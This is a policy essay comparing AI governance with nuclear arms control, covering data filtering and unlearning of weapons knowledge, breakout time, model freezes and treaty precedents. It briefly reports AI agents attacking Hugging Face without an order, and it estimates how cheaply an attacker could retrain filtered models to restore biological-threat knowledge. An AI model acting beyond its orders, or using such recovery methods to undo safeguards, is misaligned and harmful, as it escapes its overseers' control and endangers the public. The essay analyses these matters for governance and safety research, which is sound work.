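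The simplest method is data filtering, in which the developer deletes dangerous text before training starts. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. For some of the models, they first removed documents related to biological weapons, using a list of keywords and then a classifier for the doubtful cases. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. The filtered models did far worse on questions about biological threats, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The researchers then trained the models on the missing subject, as an attacker might. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models protected by methods applied after training.

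That is a large improvement on a few dozen examples, but the computing involved is still tiny:

6 × 6.9 billion weights × 300 million tokens ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP

One H100 sustaining 400 trillion FLOP per second would finish training on the attacker's 300 million tokens of text in less than nine hours. The original training took about 1,800 times as much computation. The attacker's main difficulty is collecting the text, which is about 3,000 books' worth. Collecting it may not even be necessary, because the filtered models could still use dangerous information when the researchers put it in the prompt, and a model with a search engine could look it up.

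Filtering also gets harder where useful and dangerous knowledge overlap. In August 2025, Anthropic reported its own filtering experiment, which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Random guessing would score 25% on its test of harmful knowledge. The unfiltered model scored 33.7% and the filtered one 30.8%, so filtering removed a third of the model's margin over guessing, while its useful abilities remained. But both models scored so close to chance that the result is weak evidence about how filtering would affect a frontier model.

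The second method, unlearning, tries to remove knowledge from a finished model but often only hides it. In a 2024 experiment, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger made models unlearn a set of facts and then retrained them on some of those facts. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on the others, which were not in the retraining data. Bruce Lee and colleagues found a more durable version in 2025. They used unlearning to suppress a skill, then used distillation as a further safeguard, training a partly randomised copy of the model on the suppressed model's outputs. The copy never saw the skill in use, so it had much less to recover. It was about as resistant to retraining as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and producing it took 60 to 80% of the computing that retraining from scratch would take.

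Other researchers change the original training so that the knowledge is easier to remove. In a study published in December 2025, Igor Shilov and colleagues directed what a model learned about biology into a chosen group of weights and then deleted those weights. Restoring the knowledge took an attacker seven times as many training steps as it did after an ordinary unlearning method. Their model had only 254 million weights and learned from Wikipedia, so there is little reason to expect the same factor in a model a thousand times larger.

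The same problem has arisen with narrow scientific models. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of the DNA used to train it. In 2025 other researchers retrained the model on sequences from 110 human-infecting viruses, and it became better at predicting viral sequences it had not been trained on. It was still weak on one practical test, recognising mutations that help the Covid-19 virus escape immunity, where it scored about 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

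All of these experiments concern knowledge, most of it biological. Exploit writing is harder to remove because, according to Carlini and colleagues, it comes from skill at programming and reasoning. Even if a developer deleted every description of past attacks, a strong programmer with the source code would still see what happens when a number gets too big for its storage space. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that depended on this kind of overflow. Removal might therefore work reasonably well for recipes that a model has to remember, but badly if the model can work out the dangerous information itself.

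### Uranium lies on a scale too

A defender of restrictions can reply that the continuum argument would also rule out a line on uranium enrichment, which is a continuous scale, yet governments drew one anyway. This reasoning is valid because a product can be dangerous only beyond a certain point even if no single step makes it dangerous. Whether AI has a usable line depends on what would determine where it goes.

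Physics sets the lower end of the uranium line at about 5.4% enrichment, the same figure as in 1946. A laboratory can measure the percentage without knowing who made the material or why. The 20% line is a convention, but it is a point on a curve that physics also fixes.

OpenAI's Critical threshold is the closest thing to a dividing line between dangerous and commercial AI that a developer has applied. A model crosses it if it can develop working exploits of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Somebody has to decide how many systems count as "many" and how well protected a "hardened" one must be. The systems also change, and each repaired flaw makes the test harder. Astra scored 100% on a public test of exploit writing, but OpenAI worried that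 the model had seen the answers in training, so the company built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Assaying uranium doesn't have this problem, because publishing the results doesn't affect later measurements.

Demand for the products differs even more. The owners of power reactors would gain nothing from uranium enriched to 90%. Most legitimate buyers need uranium enriched far less than a bomb requires, so a limit can be set between the two levels. Demand for AI continues past the Critical threshold. OpenAI put Astra on sale two days after announcing that the model had crossed it, and security companies want its full abilities for defence. A limit at that threshold therefore restricts who may buy a product rather than which products may be sold.

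The distance from each permitted product to its restricted counterpart is different again:

| Permitted product | Restricted counterpart | What lies between them |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium at 4.5% | Enough uranium at 90% for one weapon | About 1,660 SWU in a working plant |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Settings on Anthropic's servers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Further training by OpenAI |
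| Small model filtered of biological threats | The same model with the knowledge restored | Several hours or more of one H100's time, and a large collection of text |

The work needed to turn a commercial AI system into a dangerous one depends on who is attempting it, whereas turning civilian uranium into weapons material takes the same work whoever holds it. A customer of Fable may fail after weeks of effort, while Anthropic, or a government that can give Anthropic orders, needs no effort. Safeguards on commercial models can therefore be useful against criminals but do nothing to reassure a rival state.

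### AI breakout time

Some advocates of a pause would set the limit on AI models using breakout time, an idea borrowed from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. For AI, this would be the time a skilled and well-funded team would need to get from the best permitted model to a gravely dangerous one. Regulators would set the limit low enough to leave time for others to notice and respond.

A limit set just below the dangerous level has a clear weakness. A model at 80% of that level may be harmless in itself but could help its owner cover the remaining 20% before anyone noticed. Uranium enrichment also gets quicker towards the end, but the enriched uranium does not speed up the centrifuges, whereas a better model can speed up research on its successor.

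A September 2026 proposal suggested a breakout time of at least two to three years, leaving enough margin for error that the true figure would probably not fall below one year. Regulators could lengthen the time by allowing only weaker models or fewer chips, and would lower the permitted level if somebody discovered a more efficient training method.

The weak point is the estimate. A rough formula would be:

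AI breakout time ≈ time for research + FLOP still needed ÷ FLOP per second available

For uranium, anyone can calculate the work that remains. Nobody knows the equivalent figure for AI, and it makes an enormous difference. Suppose that an evader has 10,000 H100s, about the smallest cluster that inspectors could find without active concealment, according to *Is a pause enforceable?*, a summary of the paper by Koopmanschap and Barten. Or suppose that a large country openly leaves an agreement with a million. At 400 trillion FLOP per second per chip, the training would take this long:

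| Training still needed | 10,000 hidden chips | One million chips used openly |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP of post-training | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 5 × 10^27 FLOP, ten times the estimate for Astra | 40 years | 145 days |

The 40 years would shrink if methods kept improving. If they improved threefold every year, the evader's fastest route would be to wait almost three and a half years and then train for about eleven months, or 4.3 years in total. That would satisfy a three-year standard against hidden clusters, but the open departure would take less than five months, plus time for research. A regulator who believed the first row would have to ban today's models altogether.

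Some supporters accept that. If fully automated AI research is only one or two years away at the current pace, then Astra and Mythos 5.1 already leave too little time, and developers would have to destroy those models' weights. Inspectors could watch them delete the files but could not prove that no copy remained. By contrast, Iran shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad under the 2015 agreement, and inspectors could weigh what was left. Models with published weights set another limit, because no agreement could stop everyone from starting with them.

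### Freezing every model at today's level

Suppose instead that governments kept today's models and that all of them stayed exactly as they are. Nobody trains a new model or improves an old one, the safeguards remain in place, and customers go on using what they have. The freeze separates the dangers that already exist from those that depend on further progress:

| | Remains | Does not arrive |
|---|---|---|
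| Dangers | Exploits written by today's models, some help with known chemical and biological weapons, military use | Models that replace the rare experts needed for new weapons, AI that designs its successors unaided |
| Benefits | Coding agents, translation, document work, and gains from businesses that have yet to adopt them | Better scientific and medical models, and safety lessons learned from stronger systems |

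The dangers in the left-hand column are already serious. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judges, with some uncertainty, that the model can't yet replace the scarce specialists needed to develop a new one. If that judgement is right, a freeze would leave the first danger in place but prevent the second.

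The two existing dangers would probably develop differently. Software owners can repair the flaws that today's models can find. Epoch AI counted serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 organisations, and the number rose to 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. People looking for flaws to fix presumably found most of these, and greater spending on searches may explain part of the rise. If no stronger model were coming, defenders could gradually work through the backlog, although new software would bring new flaws. Nobody can patch the human body in the same way, so a recipe for a known pathogen would stay about as dangerous as it is now.

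The freeze would have to cover weaker models as well as the leading ones. If developers behind the frontier could catch up and publish their models' weights, today's most dangerous abilities would spread to people whom Anthropic and OpenAI now refuse, even though the leading models had not improved.

Customers would lose little at first. A business that has not yet used a coding agent could still adopt one and get the full benefit of today's technology. The loss would grow with time. Mythos 5.1 lacks information about events after June 2026 unless a user or a search tool supplies it, and a researcher with a problem that Astra cannot solve would not get a more capable AI.

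A freeze might also set back safety research, because it overlaps so much with capability research. *AI pause will likely backfire*, a 2023 essay, points to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when safety researchers had no general system to study and produced mostly theory and toy experiments. The comparison is weaker now, because researchers in a freeze could examine Astra and Mythos, which have both shown behaviour that their developers are still trying to understand. But if the freeze forbade changes to the weights, researchers could study those faults but not train a model without them.

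## Does restraint depend on isolating one step?

Governments that froze every model would not have to single out one step of AI production, because they would stop all training at once. Yet many comparisons between AI and nuclear technology assume that restraint depends on such a step. The assumption belongs to a longer argument:

1. Governments have restrained nuclear weapons because enrichment and reprocessing are separable steps.
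2. AI has no separable step.
3. Restraint requires a separable step.
4. Therefore governments cannot restrain AI.

The conclusion follows from the second and third premises alone. The nuclear history in the first premise matters only as evidence for the third, and one successful case can't show that no other method would work.

### Who holds which premise

Three critiques of the nuclear comparison contain parts of this argument, but none reaches its conclusion. Klyman and Piliero write that the line between civil and military nuclear programmes makes nonproliferation "much easier", which is a weaker claim than the first premise. They accept the second premise, although they note that advanced models need a finite physical input, chips. They reject the third because governments that cannot contain a technology can still agree on what to do with it.

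Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that the nuclear system is "essentially an export cartel". A cartel works only if its members control something that nobody else can get. They say that plutonium and enriched uranium meet this condition but that AI has no equivalent, because smugglers move chips, Chinese manufacturers may catch up and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. They conclude only that nuclear-style control will fail, and they expect more from bodies that set standards for widely available technology, such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization.

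A September 2026 article in *Foreign Affairs*, which the Azerbaijani news site Minval published in Russian, accepts that inspectors can track nuclear material much better than the components of AI. Digi24's Romanian summary, *Norocul se poate epuiza*, adds that people can copy, transfer and adapt models. But the *Foreign Affairs* article doubts that nuclear controls deserve as much credit as the first premise gives them. It calls for a system designed for AI before a disaster forces governments to build one.

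Some writers reject AI arms control outright. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) begins with AI's potential to amplify a state's power, which is why the United States and China are investing so much in it. That incentive would exist even if AI had a step that could be perfectly isolated.

### How much the two steps explain

Enrichment to bomb grade, like reprocessing, has uses other than making bombs, contrary to Klyman and Piliero's claim. American and British submarines run on uranium enriched above 90%, and a few European research reactors still use fuel at about 93%. Standard safeguards agreements allow a state to withdraw uranium from inspection to fuel a submarine. Governments can still restrict both steps because most countries can do without them.

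The *Foreign Affairs* article offers several other reasons why so few countries have the bomb. In 1963 John F. Kennedy predicted 15 to 25 nuclear powers within a decade, and today there are nine. South Korea and Taiwan gave up early weapons programmes because the United States offered them protection and access to markets, and threatened to end military support. Sweden and Switzerland stopped largely because of the cost. Argentina and Brazil changed course after returning to democracy. South Africa dismantled six finished weapons as apartheid ended. Israeli air strikes destroyed the programmes of Iraq and Syria. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea were determined enough to build weapons anyway.

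These explanations are more compatible with the first premise than they appear, because a government that applies pressure has to demand something specific. In the mid-1970s the United States pressed South Korea to cancel the purchase of a French reprocessing plant and Taiwan to give up reprocessing research. Both demands concerned equipment outsiders could recognise. Without a separable step, the United States would have had to ask for a promise about intentions, as Canada did with India's reactor.

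Other cases show that controlling the steps was neither necessary nor sufficient for restraint. Japan holds more than 8 tonnes of separated plutonium on its own territory, about a thousand significant quantities, and Brazil enriches uranium, but neither has built a bomb. Pakistan got its bomb partly because the engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, where he had worked for a supplier to an enrichment company. Controlling the two steps gave governments earlier warning and something specific to demand, but the outcome also depended on how badly a state wanted the bomb.

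Control of fissile material also does not explain why existing weapons were not fired. According to the article, a Soviet submarine came close to using a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The 81 years without nuclear war may therefore owe something to luck as well as to nuclear governance.

The non-nuclear causes of restraint apply unevenly to AI. Cost keeps most countries from training frontier models, but an AI company can earn its money back, while a bomb brings in no revenue. A country that gives up the bomb can rely on an ally's for protection, and one that gives up frontier training could similarly rent access to foreign models. Pressure works on countries that depend on a stronger partner, but it works much less well on the United States or China, which would have to restrain themselves. The superpowers' agreements with each other are therefore a better precedent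 for AI than their efforts to disarm other countries.

### Belfield's comparison

Belfield (2024) disputes the second premise in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. He argues that frontier training resembles nuclear energy because it is detectable, quantifiable and concentrated. It needs huge, expensive data centres and a steady supply of advanced chips, and only five to ten companies can afford it. The supply chain is even narrower than the nuclear one. Each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI chain have only one to three.

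Belfield proposes a treaty that relies on this bottleneck. A new international agency would certify how each country regulates frontier AI, and only certified countries could import the most advanced chips. Customs officers would not need to know whether a chip would train a dangerous model or serve a hospital, because the importing country would have accepted oversight of both. This resembles the Non-Proliferation Treaty's exchange of technology for inspection. Inspectors would still have to find out what certified countries do with their chips, and a country that can make its own would have less reason to join.

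Belfield also says the case would weaken if larger training runs stopped bringing reliable improvements, if algorithms became much more efficient, or if developers learned to train across many sites. Algorithms have improved quickly, and companies already connect distant data centres. But larger runs still bring improvements, as Astra demonstrated, so frontier training remains visible. Belfield thought that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be possible by 2030, using tens of millions of chips and about 5 gigawatts of power, which would be hard to hide. A smaller run that uses later methods to match the abilities of today's frontier is a harder problem for his treaty.

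*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history to advise on AI, and argues that even an imperfect comparison can be useful. Many of the works use the comparison to describe how rivals behave, to learn from failed policies, or to get ambitious plans considered, none of which requires the technologies to be alike. For example, the 1946 plan for an Atomic Development Authority makes a similar proposal for AI easier to take seriously. Such a review can show how scholars use the comparison, but not whether governments that follow their advice do better.

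A 2025 study by Boudreaux and colleagues, which Hatz reviews, bears on the third premise. They argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep other countries from acquiring the bomb. The United States and China have no comparable understanding of what a stable balance in AI would be. On this view, the two countries lack a shared interest, and a separable step would not give them one.

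### Banning only what others can detect

In 1963, alarm over fallout from nuclear tests gave the superpowers a shared interest, but they could not verify a complete ban. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), a set of warnings for AI policy, starts with their disagreement over inspections. The negotiators banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which instruments outside a country could detect, but not underground tests, which could pass for earthquakes.

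The treaty largely achieved its health aim. Atmospheric testing had nearly doubled the amount of radioactive carbon-14 in the air, and the level began to fall once the superpowers stopped. France and China, which had not signed, tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980. The treaty did much less to slow the arms race. About two-thirds of all American and Soviet tests took place after it, nearly all underground. In 1974 the two governments agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, but the limit formally took effect only in 1990, after they had agreed on how to measure the explosions.

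For AI, a similar treaty would ban training runs on clusters large enough for outsiders to find and allow runs on smaller ones. Developers would presumably respond as the weapon designers did, by shifting their effort to what remained legal, such as smaller runs, post-training and the search for better methods. The treaty could postpone the most dangerous abilities by years if they appear only in the largest runs. But if automated research can produce the same abilities on smaller clusters, developers would still reach them after losing some time and money.

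### Banning a purpose

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention restricts activities by their purpose instead of isolating one step. It bans developing, producing or stockpiling biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification, but it does not list forbidden organisms or limit fermenters. A laboratory can therefore legally grow anthrax for vaccine work, but not for a weapon.

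The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three official custodians, and it expanded its weapons programme soon after signing. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but had no right to inspect, and the Soviet Union could veto any investigation by the Security Council.

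The decisive evidence came from people. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that it had continued in breach of the treaty. The violation was very large and had lasted for most of two decades.

The ban may still have discouraged other countries. Nearly 190 states belong to the treaty, and investigators have found few that broke it. But many governments had little interest in these weapons even before the ban. The United States had renounced its own in 1969, partly because it saw little military use for them.

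A comparable AI treaty might forbid anyone to develop superintelligence, or to train a model for designing pathogens. Companies that announce their goals to investors would find it hard to ignore such a ban. But a government could disguise a secret project as ordinary software development, as the Soviet Union disguised Biopreparat as medical work. AI is also far more attractive to governments than anthrax was. Defectors could expose a project as large as Biopreparat, but they would be much less of a risk to an automated project with a small staff.

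### Limiting conduct

Governments can also restrict particular acts without restricting the technology itself. In the 1960s American and Soviet warships shadowed each other so closely that the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in 1967. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 required both navies to keep their distance and to stop aiming guns and missile launchers at each other in mock attacks. It did not limit the number or type of ships. Klyman and Piliero think this made the agreement more durable, because new equipment could not make it obsolete. The agreement didn't end every confrontation. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American ships in the Black Sea.

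Such rules need few inspectors because the victim witnesses the violation, as when a captain sees another ship aim its guns at his. Cyberattacks are harder to police this way because the victim may notice the damage without knowing who caused it. In 2015 Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that their governments would not steal trade secrets by hacking. Security companies saw fewer Chinese intrusions over the following year, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. Klyman and Piliero nevertheless propose a similar pledge to limit the use of AI in influence operations.

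One rule about the use of AI already exists. In November 2024, Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that AI must not replace human judgement in launching nuclear weapons (Shanahan 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*). Neither country can inspect the other's command system, but the promise may hold anyway, because a leader who hands the decision to a machine also gives up control over it.

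The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids nuclear weapons in orbit and military bases on the Moon, and it makes each country answerable for what its companies do in space. Klyman and Piliero want governments to answer for catastrophic AI systems in the same way. Governments would then have a reason to supervise their developers without first agreeing on which step is dangerous. But liability is of little use after a disaster that nobody can repair.

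A rule about what people do with AI also has a gap that naval rules lack, because a model can act without an order, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* contrasts this with American nuclear weapons, which the armed forces must keep safe, secure and under control at all times, whereas AI companies earn their money by distributing models widely. The essay criticises the nuclear comparison but recommends tighter test environments, possible delays before release and strict limits on recursive self-improvement. Those measures apply to development as well as use.

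The standards bodies that Horowitz and Kahn favour have a similar gap in coverage. The Food and Drug Administration forbids the sale of a medicine until the company has produced evidence that it is safe and effective, rather than looking for one dangerous step in making it. The same approach to AI would require regulators to define only what counts as a release. But it would not cover developers' internal use of their models, which is where automated AI research takes place.

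Rivals can cooperate on safety without agreeing to any limits. Klyman and Piliero note that the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. An AI equivalent might be a method for keeping agents inside a test environment. Hatz cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's finding that complex safety technologies are harder to share than simple ones, because engineers have to work together closely and may expose secrets. Methods for controlling AI agents would probably be complex.

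### Notice and totals

The least demanding agreements require only a warning. The Incidents at Sea Agreement requires each navy to announce dangerous manoeuvres in advance, and since 1988 the United States and Russia (at first the Soviet Union) have agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile tests. Klyman and Piliero suggest notifying other countries of AI accidents or the start of large training runs. Belfield would also begin domestic regulation with advance notice, then later require a risk assessment and perhaps official approval.

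A rough threshold is enough for requiring notice of a run, as it is for the reporting laws already in force. Notice would give other countries more warning, provided the developer tells the truth, but it would not prevent the run.

A limit on the total amount of computing would be much stricter, and inspectors would have to count chips without asking what each one does. The difficulty is the number. Suppose that a treaty tried to ensure that no country could complete a run of Astra's estimated size, 5 × 10^26 FLOP, in less than a year. If each chip sustains 400 trillion FLOP per second, the largest permitted stock is:

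5 × 10^26 FLOP ÷ (4 × 10^14 FLOP per second × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 40,000 chips

That is about 0.2% of the 20 million H100 equivalents that companies had bought worldwide by the end of 2025. A country with so few chips could hardly run the models it already has. A cap high enough to keep commercial services running would leave plenty of chips for secret training, so it could not by itself prevent frontier training runs, though it could slow the growth of computing or keep two rivals roughly equal.

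| What the agreement limits | Precedent | What others must be able to tell | What it would miss in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable activity | Test ban of 1963 | Whether a large run is taking place | Small runs and research |
| Purpose | Biological Weapons Convention | What the developer intends | Secret projects with a civilian cover |
| Conduct | Incidents at Sea Agreement | Who did what | Dangers that arise before anyone uses the model |
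| Nothing, but requires notice | Missile launch notifications | Whether a run began without notice | Everything, if the developer gives notice |
| Total quantity | Naval treaties | How many chips exist | Any run that fits within the total |

### How much cheating an agreement can tolerate

None of these precedents gave perfect assurance. The American negotiator Paul Nitze set a more practical standard for the missile treaties of the 1980s. He considered verification good enough if it would reveal a militarily significant violation in time for the other side to respond and deny the cheater any benefit.

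A simple calculation shows how the standard depends on the stakes. Suppose that a government gains G from a violation that nobody discovers and loses L from one that somebody does, and that the chance of discovery is d. Cheating does not pay if:

d > G ÷ (G + L)

If the gain from cheating equals the loss from being caught, a detection chance just above 50% is enough to deter it. If the gain is 99 times the loss, the chance has to be above 99%. Detection also has to lead to a real loss. Iran kept enriching uranium even though inspectors were reporting its growing stock.

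Horowitz and Kahn give a reason to think G is usually modest for AI. One crude bomb transforms a country's position, whereas a somewhat better model brings only a somewhat greater advantage. Inspectors could then miss small violations without ruining the agreement, much as missile treaties survived small errors in counting. Horowitz and Kahn allow one exception: superintelligence might give whoever builds it first a lasting lead. For those who expect that, G is enormous, and AI's weak results on distinctness and countability are a much more serious obstacle. Much of the disagreement about the third premise is about the size of G.

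Some strategists would raise L instead. Hatz describes a proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which the major powers deter one another from seeking dominance through superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the infrastructure it needs. Each power would need to be able to find and damage a rival's project, but would not need a treaty or a separable step. But a state that could not distinguish a bid for superintelligence from a commercial data centre might attack the wrong target. The strikes on Iran suggest that sabotage could also lead to the loss of inspection.

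### What governments agreed in 2026

Experts at a discussion reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) in March noted that no international mechanisms for governing AI existed. In September, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the American government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, according to Axios. China called the dialogue the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The two governments planned another exchange by November. As announced, the arrangement named no activity that either country would restrict. The incident channel most resembles the naval agreement and the Cold War hotline, which helped rivals manage accidents without limiting what they built.

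On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on superintelligence. It covers how companies supervise themselves, through internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, and Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI. Reports of the signing mentioned no limit on the size of training runs and no kind of research that companies must stop.

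The *Foreign Affairs* article suggests why governments have gone no further. Nuclear governance began after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, while the AI incidents of 2026 caused no large-scale harm and remain remote from most people's lives. The article expresses doubt that such incidents can sustain political pressure for long.

In the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is more urgent than designing international frameworks. A government can order its own companies to open their records, so a domestic rule can depend on distinctions that a foreign inspector could hardly check, such as whether a company intends to deploy the model it is training. Other countries would not have that access and would have to decide how much to trust the regulator.
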